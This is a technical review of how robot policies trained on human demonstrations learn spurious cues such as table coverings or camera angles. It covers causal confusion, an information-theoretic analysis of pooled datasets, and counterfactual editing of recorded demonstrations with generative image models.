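# Counterfactual data augmentation and invariance training against spurious features in robot demonstrations

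## How a robot trained on demonstrations learns the wrong cue

Imitation learning programs robots by example. A person steers a robot arm through a task, usually many times, while cameras and sensors record it, and a neural network then learns to reproduce the motions. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains a sequence of observations, the actions taken and, often, a sentence stating the task. The network learns a policy, which is a function from observations to actions. Such policies tend to work in the room where the demonstrations were recorded and fail elsewhere, partly because the network can learn to act on scenery that happened to accompany the task, such as a tablecloth or a camera angle. Counterfactual data augmentation counters this by adding edited copies of the demonstrations with different scenery. Invariance training changes the training objective to penalize reliance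 on the scenery.

The most common form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning. At each time step t, the policy receives an image and an instruction and outputs an action â_t. In *HyperVLA* (2025), a paper on reducing the compute needed to run robot policies, the loss is the squared difference (â_t − a_t)² between this action and the demonstrator's action a_t. Training minimises the average loss over all recorded frames, and the loss does not depend on why the demonstrator chose each action.

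Many of the largest current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). These start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. Either that network predicts the robot's actions itself, or a second network, called the action expert, computes them from the first network's internal representations (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026, *When Listening Becomes Easier*). Researchers hope the policy inherits enough understanding of language to follow instructions.

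### The cup and the cloth

One can describe a robot's situation as a list of factors: the instruction, the position of the target, the background, the camera angle and so on. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide the list into task-relevant factors u, which causally influence the correct action a, and irrelevant factors v, which do not. The correct behaviour then satisfies

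P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

Once u is known, v should not change the action. But if u and v are not independent in the training data, v also predicts the action, because u determines it. This link between v and the action is a spurious correlation. A shortcut is a learned rule that acts on v because v predicted the action in training. Which factors belong in v depends on the task. A cloth's colour is irrelevant when a robot is putting away a cup but essential when it is sorting laundry. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make the same point more generally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, where they say that an analyst judges whether a dependence is spurious with a particular use in mind.

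Suppose a team records demonstrations of a robot arm putting a cup in one of two trays. On Monday, a blue cloth covers the table and every demonstration has the instruction "put the cup in the left tray". On Tuesday, the table is bare wood and every instruction is "put the cup in the right tray". A network trained on these demonstrations could learn to use the tray named in the instruction, or it could learn to go left when it sees blue cloth and right when it sees wood. Both rules output the same action on every recorded frame, so they have the same training loss. Validating on held-out demonstrations from those two days would not show which rule the network learned, because the cloth still appears only with the "left" instruction and the bare wood only with the "right" one.

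The argument survives when the match is only approximate. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, measure loss by negative log-likelihood, whose lowest achievable value is the conditional entropy H, the uncertainty about the action that remains given the inputs. Write o for the image and l for the instruction, and suppose the image nearly gives the instruction away, so that H(l | o) ≤ ε. Then

H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a) ≤ H(l | o) ≤ ε.

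The left-hand side is the gap between the best policy that never receives the instruction and the best policy that does. With the cup and the cloth, ε is zero. The bound shows that a policy using the shortcut can do almost as well as one that receives the instruction, but not that training will find the shortcut. Xu and colleagues argue that it will because a rule that uses only the image is simpler, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The outcome varies between networks. When Gerigk and colleagues trained several VLAs on the same demonstrations, in which each task had its own camera angle, the small model SmolVLA showed no shortcut behaviour, while a version of it built on another vision-language model, PaliGemma, was the most prone to it.

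What separates the two rules is a crossed test, which pairs each task with the cue that accompanied the other task in training.

| Instruction | Table | In training? | Policy that uses the instruction | Policy that uses the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left tray | blue cloth | yes | left | left |
| right tray | bare wood | yes | right | right |
| left tray | bare wood | no | left | right |
| right tray | blue cloth | no | right | left |

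The first two rows are in-distribution (ID) conditions, which match the training data, and the last two are out-of-distribution (OOD). The shortcut rate is the share of crossed-test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue indicates instead of the one instructed. This rate is worth reporting alongside the success rate because some failures, such as dropping the cup between the trays, don't involve the shortcut. In simulated tasks with bowls, Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location.

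Physical robots fail this test. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations that always paired one instruction with one camera position and a second instruction with another. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the arm carried out the first instruction. Across the swapped pairings of instruction and camera position, it succeeded 20% of the time. An imperfect correlation can also mislead a policy. *CUPID* (2025) presents a method for selecting demonstrations and tests it on an arm that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion was only more frequent with one background colour, yet the policy succeeded in just 44% of trials. A white background often triggered the horizontal pull even though another book lay on top, and that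 book fell. Success rose to 84% after filtering out the demonstrations that drove the failures, which were horizontal pulls in front of a white background.

Standard benchmarks can hide this because they test on the pairings used in training. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions still succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction only at test time, on the simulated tabletop benchmark LIBERO. Success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, the successor of π0, and from 97.1% to 69.1% for another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. In the one group of tasks that all share a scene, π0.5 succeeded in only 10.2% of attempts without the instruction, which is what one would expect if it had been using the scene to identify the task.

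Fang and colleagues then gave the robots new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old training task 60.9% of the time. No one had demonstrated the new tasks in those scenes, so the low success rate on them would prove little by itself. But it is hard to explain why π0.5 completed the old task so often unless it was relying on the scene as a shortcut instead of following the instruction.

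The wrong cue can also be the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a failure in which the policy uses the instruction to select a familiar trajectory without locating the object in the image.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave this family of failures its name, although the paper mostly uses the term "causal misidentification". In its opening example, one network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and a second learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The second network drives better even though it has less information.

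De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in five standard control problems: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a small symbol on the game screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens were unchanged. Both versions used the same network architectures and demonstrations, and all policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score, while the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy scored lower than the original policy even though its validation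 loss was also lower.

The extra information hurt because the previous action came from the expert in the recordings but from the policy itself once it was in control. An expert's successive actions are often alike, so repeating the last one predicts the expert's recorded actions well. When the policy is in control, the same habit leads it to repeat its own mistakes. Later work treats this self-copying as a problem in its own right. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results from Wang and colleagues. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

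Their remedy has two stages. Suppose the observation X consists of n separate factors, each of which either is or is not a cause of the expert's action. That gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, and a string G of n zeros and ones can represent each of them. A single network learns all the corresponding policies at once:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The product X ⊙ G sets every factor that G marks as a non-cause to zero, and the network also receives G. G changes at random during training, so the network learns to imitate the expert from any subset of the factors.

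In the second stage, intervention, the algorithm asks an expert, if one is available, what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. Otherwise it runs the candidates in the environment and favours the graphs whose policies earn more reward. Trying all 2ⁿ graphs would take too long, so the method fits one weight per factor by linear regression and uses the weights to infer which factors to keep.

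On MountainCar and Hopper, running the candidate policies recovered the correct graph and came close to the original policies' scores within tens of episodes. On the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers with a separate network. With policy runs, the method then matched the unconfounded policy on Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confounded one in Enduro, but expert queries were ineffective. The method also depends on inputs that keep the underlying variables separate. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar variables by a random rotation, scores dropped from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

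That last condition is hard to meet with camera images. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) adds a search over causal graphs to a transformer-based robot policy and reports better generalization than the same policy without it. Its image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers (512 × 15 × 20), so there are too many possible graphs to search them all.

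Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that a confounder in the strict sense is an unobserved common cause, and that all variables in these experiments were observed. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into states that are rare in the demonstrations. On their account, behavioural cloning would recover the expert given a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data that covered every situation.

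In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) removed the shortage of data by training on an endless stream of fresh simulated demonstrations. Giving the policy its history still lowered the loss but could hurt performance. They leave open whether the reason is causal confusion or that a larger input leaves more room for distribution shift.

The dispute matters less than it seems to for the cup and the cloth, because Spencer's guarantee requires data that cover every situation, and no demonstration shows "left tray" on bare wood. More demonstrations from Mondays and Tuesdays would not add one. The brake light responds to the policy's own actions, so the policy's failure appears as soon as it drives the car. The robot's actions don't affect the cloth, however, so the robot can work without error for months until somebody changes the table.

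### Why the demonstrations cannot settle it

Even a cleverer statistical analysis of the recordings may not find the true cause. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, using data pooled in equal parts from two sources.

In one possible world, X₁ causes Y. Y equals X₁ with probability 0.75, and X₂ then copies Y with probability 0.8 in one source and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average. In another, X₂ causes Y. Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85, and X₁ then copies Y with probability 0.8 in one source and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average. In both worlds, both features match Y in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, only X₁ matches in 11.25%, only X₂ matches in 21.25%, and neither matches in 3.75%. Because the pooled data are identical, any procedure that uses only those data must give the same answer in both worlds and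 be wrong in one of them.

Lin and colleagues also tested this on images of coloured digits. A method that infers the grouping reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the cause and 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true grouping reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

The cup recordings are a purer case of the same ambiguity, because two different explanations would produce identical files. The demonstrator may have obeyed the instruction, or may have followed a house rule that cups on blue cloth go left, with someone writing the instructions afterwards to describe what happened.

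Standard algorithms for inferring causes from passive data have the same problem, and they have a further weakness in control tasks. They test whether a factor still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues ran that test on MountainCar and found all three variables, two real causes and one nuisance, nearly uninformative, because the physics made each variable a function of the past. An instruction that stays constant through an episode can also be predicted from the past, so the test would discard it even though it should decide which tray the robot uses.

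To settle the matter, someone would have to intervene by pulling the cloth off the table and asking the demonstrator for the left tray again. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler. Looking at days when the sprinkler happened to run mixes in the effect of the season, which switching it on oneself avoids.

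Every remedy therefore adds information that the demonstrations lack. Someone who repaints the cloth in a recorded image assumes that the correct action stays the same. Someone who applies a mask, which labels pixels as robot, object or background, has decided which of those pixels matter. Methods that compare groups of demonstrations, called environments, need a grouping in which the link between cloth and tray varies in strength. New interaction can show which cue matters, but it takes robot time or an expert's time. A network's built-in biases can also affect which cue it learns, which is presumably why SmolVLA avoided the problem, but nobody chose them for that purpose. As Kaddour and colleagues note, causal assumptions are often untestable with the data at hand, so a wrong one may not show up until the robot is in use.

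A counterfactual scene is a demonstration altered to show what the scene would have looked like had one factor differed, with the correct action known. For example, the cup, trays and instruction might stay the same while wood replaces the cloth. A policy is invariant if its action does not change when only an irrelevant factor changes. Veitch and colleagues write this as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of that factor, where X(z) is the input that would have occurred had the factor taken the value z. A recorded scene and a counterfactual copy that differs only in an irrelevant factor can be used to test invariance, and training on many such pairs is one way to achieve it. A penalty in the training loss can also encourage invariance without edited scenes, but it can act only on statistical patterns that invariance implies, because no one ever observes the same moment both with and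 without the cloth.

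## When new data breaks a correlation and when it only dilutes it

Suppose the team with the cup and the two trays collects more demonstrations. It could buy more tablecloths and use a different shade of blue every Monday, or it could keep the tables it has and record the left tray on bare wood a few times. Both plans make the dataset more varied, but only the second adds frames where the cloth predicts the wrong action. Gerigk and colleagues write that more data reduces shortcut learning only when it introduces the relevant variation.

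Xing and colleagues developed a theory of this for datasets pooled from several sources and tested its predictions in simulation. The theory uses entropy and mutual information, both from information theory.

### Measuring the link in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before seeing it. If the value x occurs with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

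and its unit is the bit. An even choice between two trays has an entropy of 1 bit, which corresponds to the single yes-or-no question needed to find out which tray it is. Four equally likely trays have 2 bits and eight have 3. If the answer is "left" 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess is usually right. A quantity that never changes has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

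I(u, v) = H(u) − H(u | v).

Here H(u | v) is the average entropy of u that remains once v is known. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when u and v are independent. Let u be the tray in the instruction and v the table. In the original recordings, H(u) is 1 bit and the table determines the tray, so H(u | v) is 0 and I(u, v) is 1 bit.

To compare datasets of different sizes and kinds, Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average of the two entropies:

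Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

This normalized mutual information runs from 0 to 1. For the cup and the cloth it is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1, the strongest link possible.

### More variety in separate sets

Large robot datasets usually combine smaller ones that different laboratories recorded with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Xing and colleagues model such a dataset as a mixture of equally weighted sub-datasets. They assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset, so any link between them comes from combining the sub-datasets.

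Take two sub-datasets that have no value of u and no value of v in common. It takes 1 bit to say which of them a frame came from, and this bit adds to the average entropy inside them:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2,

and likewise for v. Seeing v identifies the sub-dataset. Because of the independence assumption it gives no further information about u, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. Substituting these values gives

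Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

C is the total variety inside the two sub-datasets. In the original cup recordings, each day has one tray and one table, so C = 0 and Ī = 1. Suppose instead there are four trays on the left and four on the right, and the team uses four blue cloths on Mondays and four wooden tables on Tuesdays, in every combination possible on each day. Each of the four entropies is then 2 bits, so C is 8 bits and Ī falls to 4/12, or 1/3.

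Xing and colleagues conclude that a lack of diversity strengthens spurious correlations. That is true of the normalized measure, but I(u, v) stays at 1 bit however large C becomes, because every blue cloth still goes with a left-hand tray. As long as the sets remain disjoint, more variety only dilutes the link by adding other information about the scene.

Dilution can still help, depending on which factor varies. With four trays on each side, the cloth narrows eight possibilities to four, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly at most a quarter of the time. A policy therefore has to use the instruction to fit the demonstrations. If instead only the tables vary, with sixteen cloths on Mondays, sixteen wooden tables on Tuesdays and still one tray per side, C is again 8 bits and Ī is again 1/3. But the table now determines the tray completely, so a policy could fit every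 frame without the instruction. A rule that lists 32 tables is presumably harder to learn than one that lists two, but if all sixteen cloths are blue, the policy could rely on the color instead.

Pooling more sets of this kind makes the link stronger. With m disjoint sub-datasets of equal size, v identifies one of m sources and the mutual information is log₂ m. If each sub-dataset has 2 bits of variety in u and 2 in v, Ī is 0.33 for two sub-datasets and 0.70 for 27. Xing and colleagues give their formula only for two, but they also warn that adding more data with the same fragmentation can harm generalization. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that compare groups of data. If the spurious link does not differ detectably between the groups, it can be impossible to identify the features a model should use, even with unlimited data.

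### What overlap changes

Overlap means that the same value of a factor occurs in both sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues measure it by taking every shared value and adding up the share of each sub-dataset that has it, for u and for v. Call the total K. It is 0 if the sub-datasets have nothing in common and 4 if they have every value in common. Their bound is

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

When K = 0, this is the formula for disjoint sets. When K = 4, the bound is zero and the link is gone, even if C does not grow.

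For example, the team could add a middle tray and record it on both days, as often as that day's usual tray. The middle tray then makes up half of each day's data, so K = 1. Each day now has 1 bit of variety in its instructions, so C = 2, and the bound is 3/5. The exact value of Ī is 0.4, and the mutual information has dropped from 1 bit to 0.5. Xing and colleagues call such recordings a "bridge", and adding one removed the shortcut on a physical arm. This is a little surprising, because there is still no demonstration of the left tray on bare wood, and the table still separates "left" from "right" in all the old recordings. The network has to learn from the middle tray that the table doesn't matter, and generalize that to the other trays.

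The bound also requires the shared values to be equally frequent in both sub-datasets, which is an unstated assumption of the proof. Suppose the left tray and the blue cloth each appear in 90% of Monday's demonstrations and 10% of Tuesday's, and are independent within each day. Every value is shared, so K = 4 and the bound is zero. But over the two days together, the usual pairing of cloth and tray occurs in 82% of demonstrations, and the mutual information between them is 0.32 bits.

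Recording everything on the blue cloth also reaches zero, and it takes little effort. H(v) is then 0, so the cloth cannot predict anything. The policy may fail on wood, because its training data contains none. Xing and colleagues nevertheless recommend this for factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, so that effort can go into varying the others systematically. They point out that the developers of π0.5 and of Google's Gemini Robotics models collected data in roughly this way.

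### How much of the data to edit

Someone who can edit the recorded images doesn't need to record the missing combinations. Xing and colleagues don't calculate how much editing this takes, but the example of the cup and the cloth is simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose the table in a share s of the demonstrations is replaced with one drawn at random from the two originals, while the instruction and actions stay the same. Half of these draws return the table that was already there, so table and task still agree in 1 − s/2 of the data. Both tables and both trays remain equally common, so the mutual information between table and task is 1 − h(s/2), where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p.

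| Share edited, s | Cloth and task agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.9 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

Augmentation usually keeps the originals and adds altered copies. Adding one copy of each demonstration with a randomly drawn table gives s = 0.5, and reaching 0.9 takes nine copies. Choosing the table deliberately is much more efficient. One copy of each demonstration with the *other* table makes all four combinations equally common, so the mutual information is zero.

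The result is different if the edits use only new backgrounds, such as marble and grass. Suppose half of the data gets a new background, chosen without regard to the task, while the other half keeps its original table. The blue cloth still appears only with "left", so it still predicts "left" perfectly. The mutual information is 0.5 bits, because the background identifies the tray in the unedited half and carries no information about it in the edited half. Adding more kinds of background does not change this number, but it lowers the normalized measure to 0.22 with 16 new backgrounds and 0.13 with 1,024, so the normalized measure is a poor guide here.

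New backgrounds force the policy to use the instruction when it sees marble or grass, and it may then use the instruction everywhere. But a hybrid rule fits the same data perfectly: go left on blue cloth, go right on bare wood, and follow the instruction on anything else. A network may well not learn this rule, because it is more complicated, but nothing in the training data excludes it. Testing on more new backgrounds wouldn't reveal it, since the hybrid rule follows the instruction there. Only a crossed test, which pairs each original table with the opposite instruction, would reveal it. Dropping the unedited recordings would also fix this, because neither original table would then appear in training.

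### Why a weak link can still mislead

With s = 0.1, one demonstration in twenty contradicts the cloth rule, and a policy must use the instruction to fit those demonstrations. They may still be too few to stop it from relying on the cloth, since a partial correlation misled the policy in the bookshelf experiment in *CUPID*.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Let the action be +1 for right and −1 for left. The instruction u takes the same two values. The table v is +3 for wood and −3 for blue cloth, a larger range because images of two different tables differ more than two short sentences do. The model predicts ω₁u + ω₂v, and both weights start at zero. Many pairs of weights fit the original recordings perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, ends at ω₁ = 0.1 and ω₂ = 0.3. The table then contributes 0.9 of the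 output and the instruction 0.1. Given "right" on blue cloth, the model outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and goes left.

Xing and colleagues analyse the first step of this process, when the weights are zero. The gradient for each factor is then proportional to the factor's covariance with the action, and this covariance grows with the distance between the two sub-datasets along that factor. They argue that a policy is therefore more likely to learn a shortcut when the sub-datasets are further apart along the irrelevant factors than along the relevant ones.

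Once any demonstration has the other table, only ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 0 fit exactly, so in principle even a small edit removes the shortcut, though training takes longer to do so. With s = 0.1, the slower of the two directions in which the weights can move converges about 56 times more slowly than the faster one, and with s = 0.5 about 13 times. If training stops early, part of the shortcut remains. Real policies are not linear, so these ratios are not predictions, but they suggest why the number of contradicting examples matters.

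When some demonstrations break the correlation, a team can also drop or down-weight the ones that support the shortcut, as *CUPID* does. This can't help with the original cup recordings, because none of them shows the left tray on wood.

### The largest open dataset

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, with over a million episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets, a selection used to train several well-known policies.

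They converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers with two pretrained vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For two such lists x and y, scaled to length 1, they calculated similarity as e^(−t‖x − y‖²), where a larger t means that only very close pairs count. The diversity of a sub-dataset is one divided by the average similarity of its pairs. The disparity between sub-datasets is the same calculation for pairs from different sub-datasets.

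Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than common image datasets such as ImageNet and COCO. Even DROID, whose creators set out to vary its scenes, scored several orders of magnitude lower. On the disparity measure, the OXE sub-datasets looked more alike than the image datasets did when t was small, but less alike when t was large. Xing and colleagues explain that nearly all the images show an indoor tabletop, so none are very far apart, but each laboratory's images form their own cluster, so images from different laboratories are never very close either.

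The sub-datasets share almost no instructions. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.70%) have any task in common. These counts understate the overlap if laboratories word the same task differently. Measured by a text network's features, the instructions are closer together across OXE than across the comparison datasets, because so many of them involve picking up or opening something. The images are further apart than the instructions, and the linear analysis predicts that a policy will follow the images in that case.

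Xing and colleagues demonstrated the problem in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces scenes from two of the sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. They instructed three OXE-trained policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, but all three consistently tried to pick up a coke can, a task found only in RT-1.

The measurements also give reason to doubt the assumption that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues consider it approximately true because laboratories control their recording conditions. It seems to hold for Language Table, where the lighting changed occasionally, regardless of the task. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 data, however, the people in the background moved over time as the task also changed, so backgrounds and tasks are correlated. The CMU Stretch data consists of separate scenes with separate tasks. Where independence fails, the average mutual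 information within the sub-datasets adds to the 1 bit that comes from the differences between them, so the true total is higher than in the theory.

None of this directly measures I(u, v) for OXE. The image features mix relevant and irrelevant factors, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much factors such as target positions vary or identify which correlations the policies use.

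Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, came closer to a direct measurement on smaller datasets. They trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single random frame and calculated the remaining entropy. For ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, it was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, or practically zero. For their own simulated dataset, with 75 instructions and randomized objects and cameras, it was 0.072, still under 2% of what it would be if the 75 instructions were equally common and the images gave no hint. It may be this low partly because many frames show the arm already on its way to the target.

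### Tests in simulation

To check the theory, Xing and colleagues built correlated datasets from ten LIBERO tasks. In each task, the arm puts a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differ in the bowl's starting position and the instruction that describes it. The researchers removed a second bowl from the scene and used the camera's viewpoint as the irrelevant factor. Each of the two sub-datasets paired a different range of viewpoints with a different set of bowl positions. They rendered 50 original demonstrations per task from four random viewpoints each, which gave 200 per task. The crossed test used bowl positions from one sub-dataset with viewpoints from the other.

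The experiments covered three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction; MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters; and π0. Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA learned from scratch, while π0 started from its pretrained weights. For each policy, the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, moved the two ranges closer together, increased the number of bowl positions per sub-dataset from one to five, and varied whether the two sets of positions were separate or intermingled.

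More diversity and less disparity both reduced reliance on the shortcut, and every policy went from zero success on the crossed test to at least some. However, more bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suspect that without an instruction it has trouble identifying which part of the image matters. π0 also relied on the shortcut, despite its pretraining. The policies tended to stop using the shortcut before they had fully learned the task, so in some settings the arm no longer followed the viewpoint but still failed.

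These results support the theory's qualitative prediction more than its formula. In the formula, viewpoints one degree apart are as different as viewpoints eighty degrees apart, but a network can often cope with a viewpoint near one it has seen. Widening a range around a fixed centre also moves its edge toward the other range, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of closeness. Xing and colleagues also chose the viewpoints for each policy to capture the point where its behaviour changed. The curves therefore show that such a point exists, but not how much variety another robot would need, and they can't be used to compare policies.

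Human evaluators scored the shortcut measure by watching a video of every trial. They gave a trial 1 if the robot clearly performed the task that went with the viewpoint, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if it hesitated or reached for a point between the two. The average is close to a shortcut rate, but the half points depend on judgement. The success rates, which do not have this problem, moved in the same direction.

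Adding variety did harm in one experiment by Xing and colleagues, who increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own. MiniVLA's success on the crossed test fell to zero, although the test used the same bowl positions and viewpoints as before. The change had strengthened the correlation between viewpoint and task. When five tasks share each of two viewpoints, the viewpoint carries 1 bit about the task and Ī is 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, it carries all 3.32 bits and Ī is 1. A laboratory that moves its camera whenever it starts a new task would create the same kind of dataset.

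The LIBERO tasks that share a scene, on which π0.5 did badly without the instruction, also allow a comparison of data with and without overlap. *LangForce* trained a policy without instructions on all four of the benchmark's task groups. The policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts in the three groups where each scene goes with one task, but in only 9.8% in the group with the shared scene, where a policy given the instructions reached 97.4%. Varied scenery did not have the same effect as overlap. On Bridge and Fractal, two large sets of real recordings, the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, yet the policy without instructions had a success rate near zero in the SIMPLER simulator.

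### When breaking the link is not enough

A policy may fail to learn the right rule even after a shortcut is removed. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) had a simulated arm pick one of five objects by name. The misleading link was between an object's name and its place on the table. In one experiment, each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and the test placed it in the other two. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of trials with familiar object-region pairings and in none with new ones. It reached the right object every time in the familiar regions, so it must have used the image to choose among the three. That ability did not extend to the other two regions, where it got within 5 cm of the object in 2% of trials.

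The researchers then placed the objects at random over the whole table, which removes the link entirely. SmolVLA succeeded 2% of the time after training on 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000. The larger π0.5 went from 4% to 6%. With only one object on the table, SmolVLA reached 15%, so choosing the object was a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it.

The length of the training run weakens the comparison between 10,000 and 100,000 demonstrations. The default run had 30,000 steps of 128 samples, or 3.84 million samples, while 100,000 demonstrations of 50 time steps each contain 5 million, so the run would not have covered the larger dataset even once. Longer training might have improved the result.

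Other experiments found that policies can combine factors they have only seen separately. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) compared ways of choosing which combinations of factors, such as object type and table texture, to record. On a real robot, a policy trained on a well-chosen selection succeeded in 77.5% of attempts in new environments with unseen combinations, compared with 2.5% when data collection ignored such variation. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with a few matched combinations of object texture and shape, added others in rounds, and reports gains of over 45% with a fifth to a tenth of the demonstrations. So a team may not have to record every cloth with every tray, but SmolVLA's failure in the two held-out regions is a reason to run the crossed test before relying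 on that.

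## Editing recorded demonstrations with generative image and video models

The team can repaint the cloth in the frames it already has instead of recording the left tray on bare wood. Since 2023, most work on repainting has used diffusion models. These networks, usually guided by a text prompt, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce an image or video.

In symbols, the editor turns a recorded image o_t into

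õ_t = g(o_t, m_t, p, z),

where m_t is the mask of pixels it may change, p is the prompt and z is the random noise. The training set then gains the triple (õ_t, l̃, a_t). The instruction l̃ is either the original or a rewritten one, and the action a_t comes straight from the recording. Behavioural cloning treats this triple like any other frame, so the training loss stays the same.

### What each step assumes

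The editor first has to mark the pixels of the robot and the objects that matter as protected, because the generator may repaint everything else. In the cup recordings, these are the arm, the cup and the trays. An object detector can find the objects by name. Researchers can locate the arm more exactly if they have calibrated the cameras by measuring each one's position and optics. Software can then use the joint angles recorded with each frame to pose a 3D model of the arm and project it into the image. If the protected area is too small, the generator may repaint a fingertip, and if it is too large, a rim of blue cloth remains around the cup in every edited image.

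The next step is the prompt, which a person can write or a language model can propose. It should change only factors that are irrelevant to the task. It should also not depend on the task, or the new scenery will also become a cue. The systems described below generate new scenery and do not swap backgrounds between tasks, so the hybrid rule from the cup example would still fit the data wherever they keep the unedited recordings.

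The generator then inpaints the unprotected area, filling it with new content. This assumes that the result makes physical sense, for example that a new counter is as high as the table it replaces and that the cup still stands on it.

A demonstration's language instruction needs rewriting only if the edit makes it false, for example by turning the cup it mentions into a green bowl. The new wording usually comes from the prompt given to the generator, so it is correct only if the edited image or video matches that prompt.

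Editing the images in a demonstration leaves the recorded actions unchanged, so the method assumes that those actions are still correct in the edited scene. This is true if the edit changes only irrelevant factors, but an image generator does not check that. It may put a vase where the arm is about to move, or replace the cup with a taller one that the recorded motion would knock over. Weight and friction barely show in an image, so an edited image can look right even though the recorded grip would fail. Chen, Mandi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Controllable Augmentations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, warn of collisions and of objects left hanging in the air. They also point out that editing can supply new images for existing actions but not new actions. When an edit makes the recorded actions wrong, training continues as usual and the policy learns a motion that doesn't fit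 the scene.

### GenAug: depth maps and object models

*GenAug* (Chen, Kiami and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systems of this kind, used a task that easily satisfies the assumption that an edit leaves the recorded action valid. An arm with a suction gripper picked up objects from above. The policy received one view of the table and an instruction, then chose one point for picking up and one for putting down. Each demonstration was therefore a single image with two points marked on it, and an edit was safe as long as both points stayed valid.

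Chen and colleagues also gave the generator a depth map, which records each pixel's distance from the camera, to keep the geometry right. They changed an object's colour or material by keeping its mask and depth and varying the prompt. To replace a basket with a bucket, they rendered a 3D model of a bucket from the same camera position and used the generator to paint its surface. They added distractors (objects with no role in the task) in the same way and removed any whose bounding box overlapped the target or the receptacle. They changed the background by repainting everything except the objects. These edits required a depth camera, 40 object models and hand-drawn masks for the original demonstrations.

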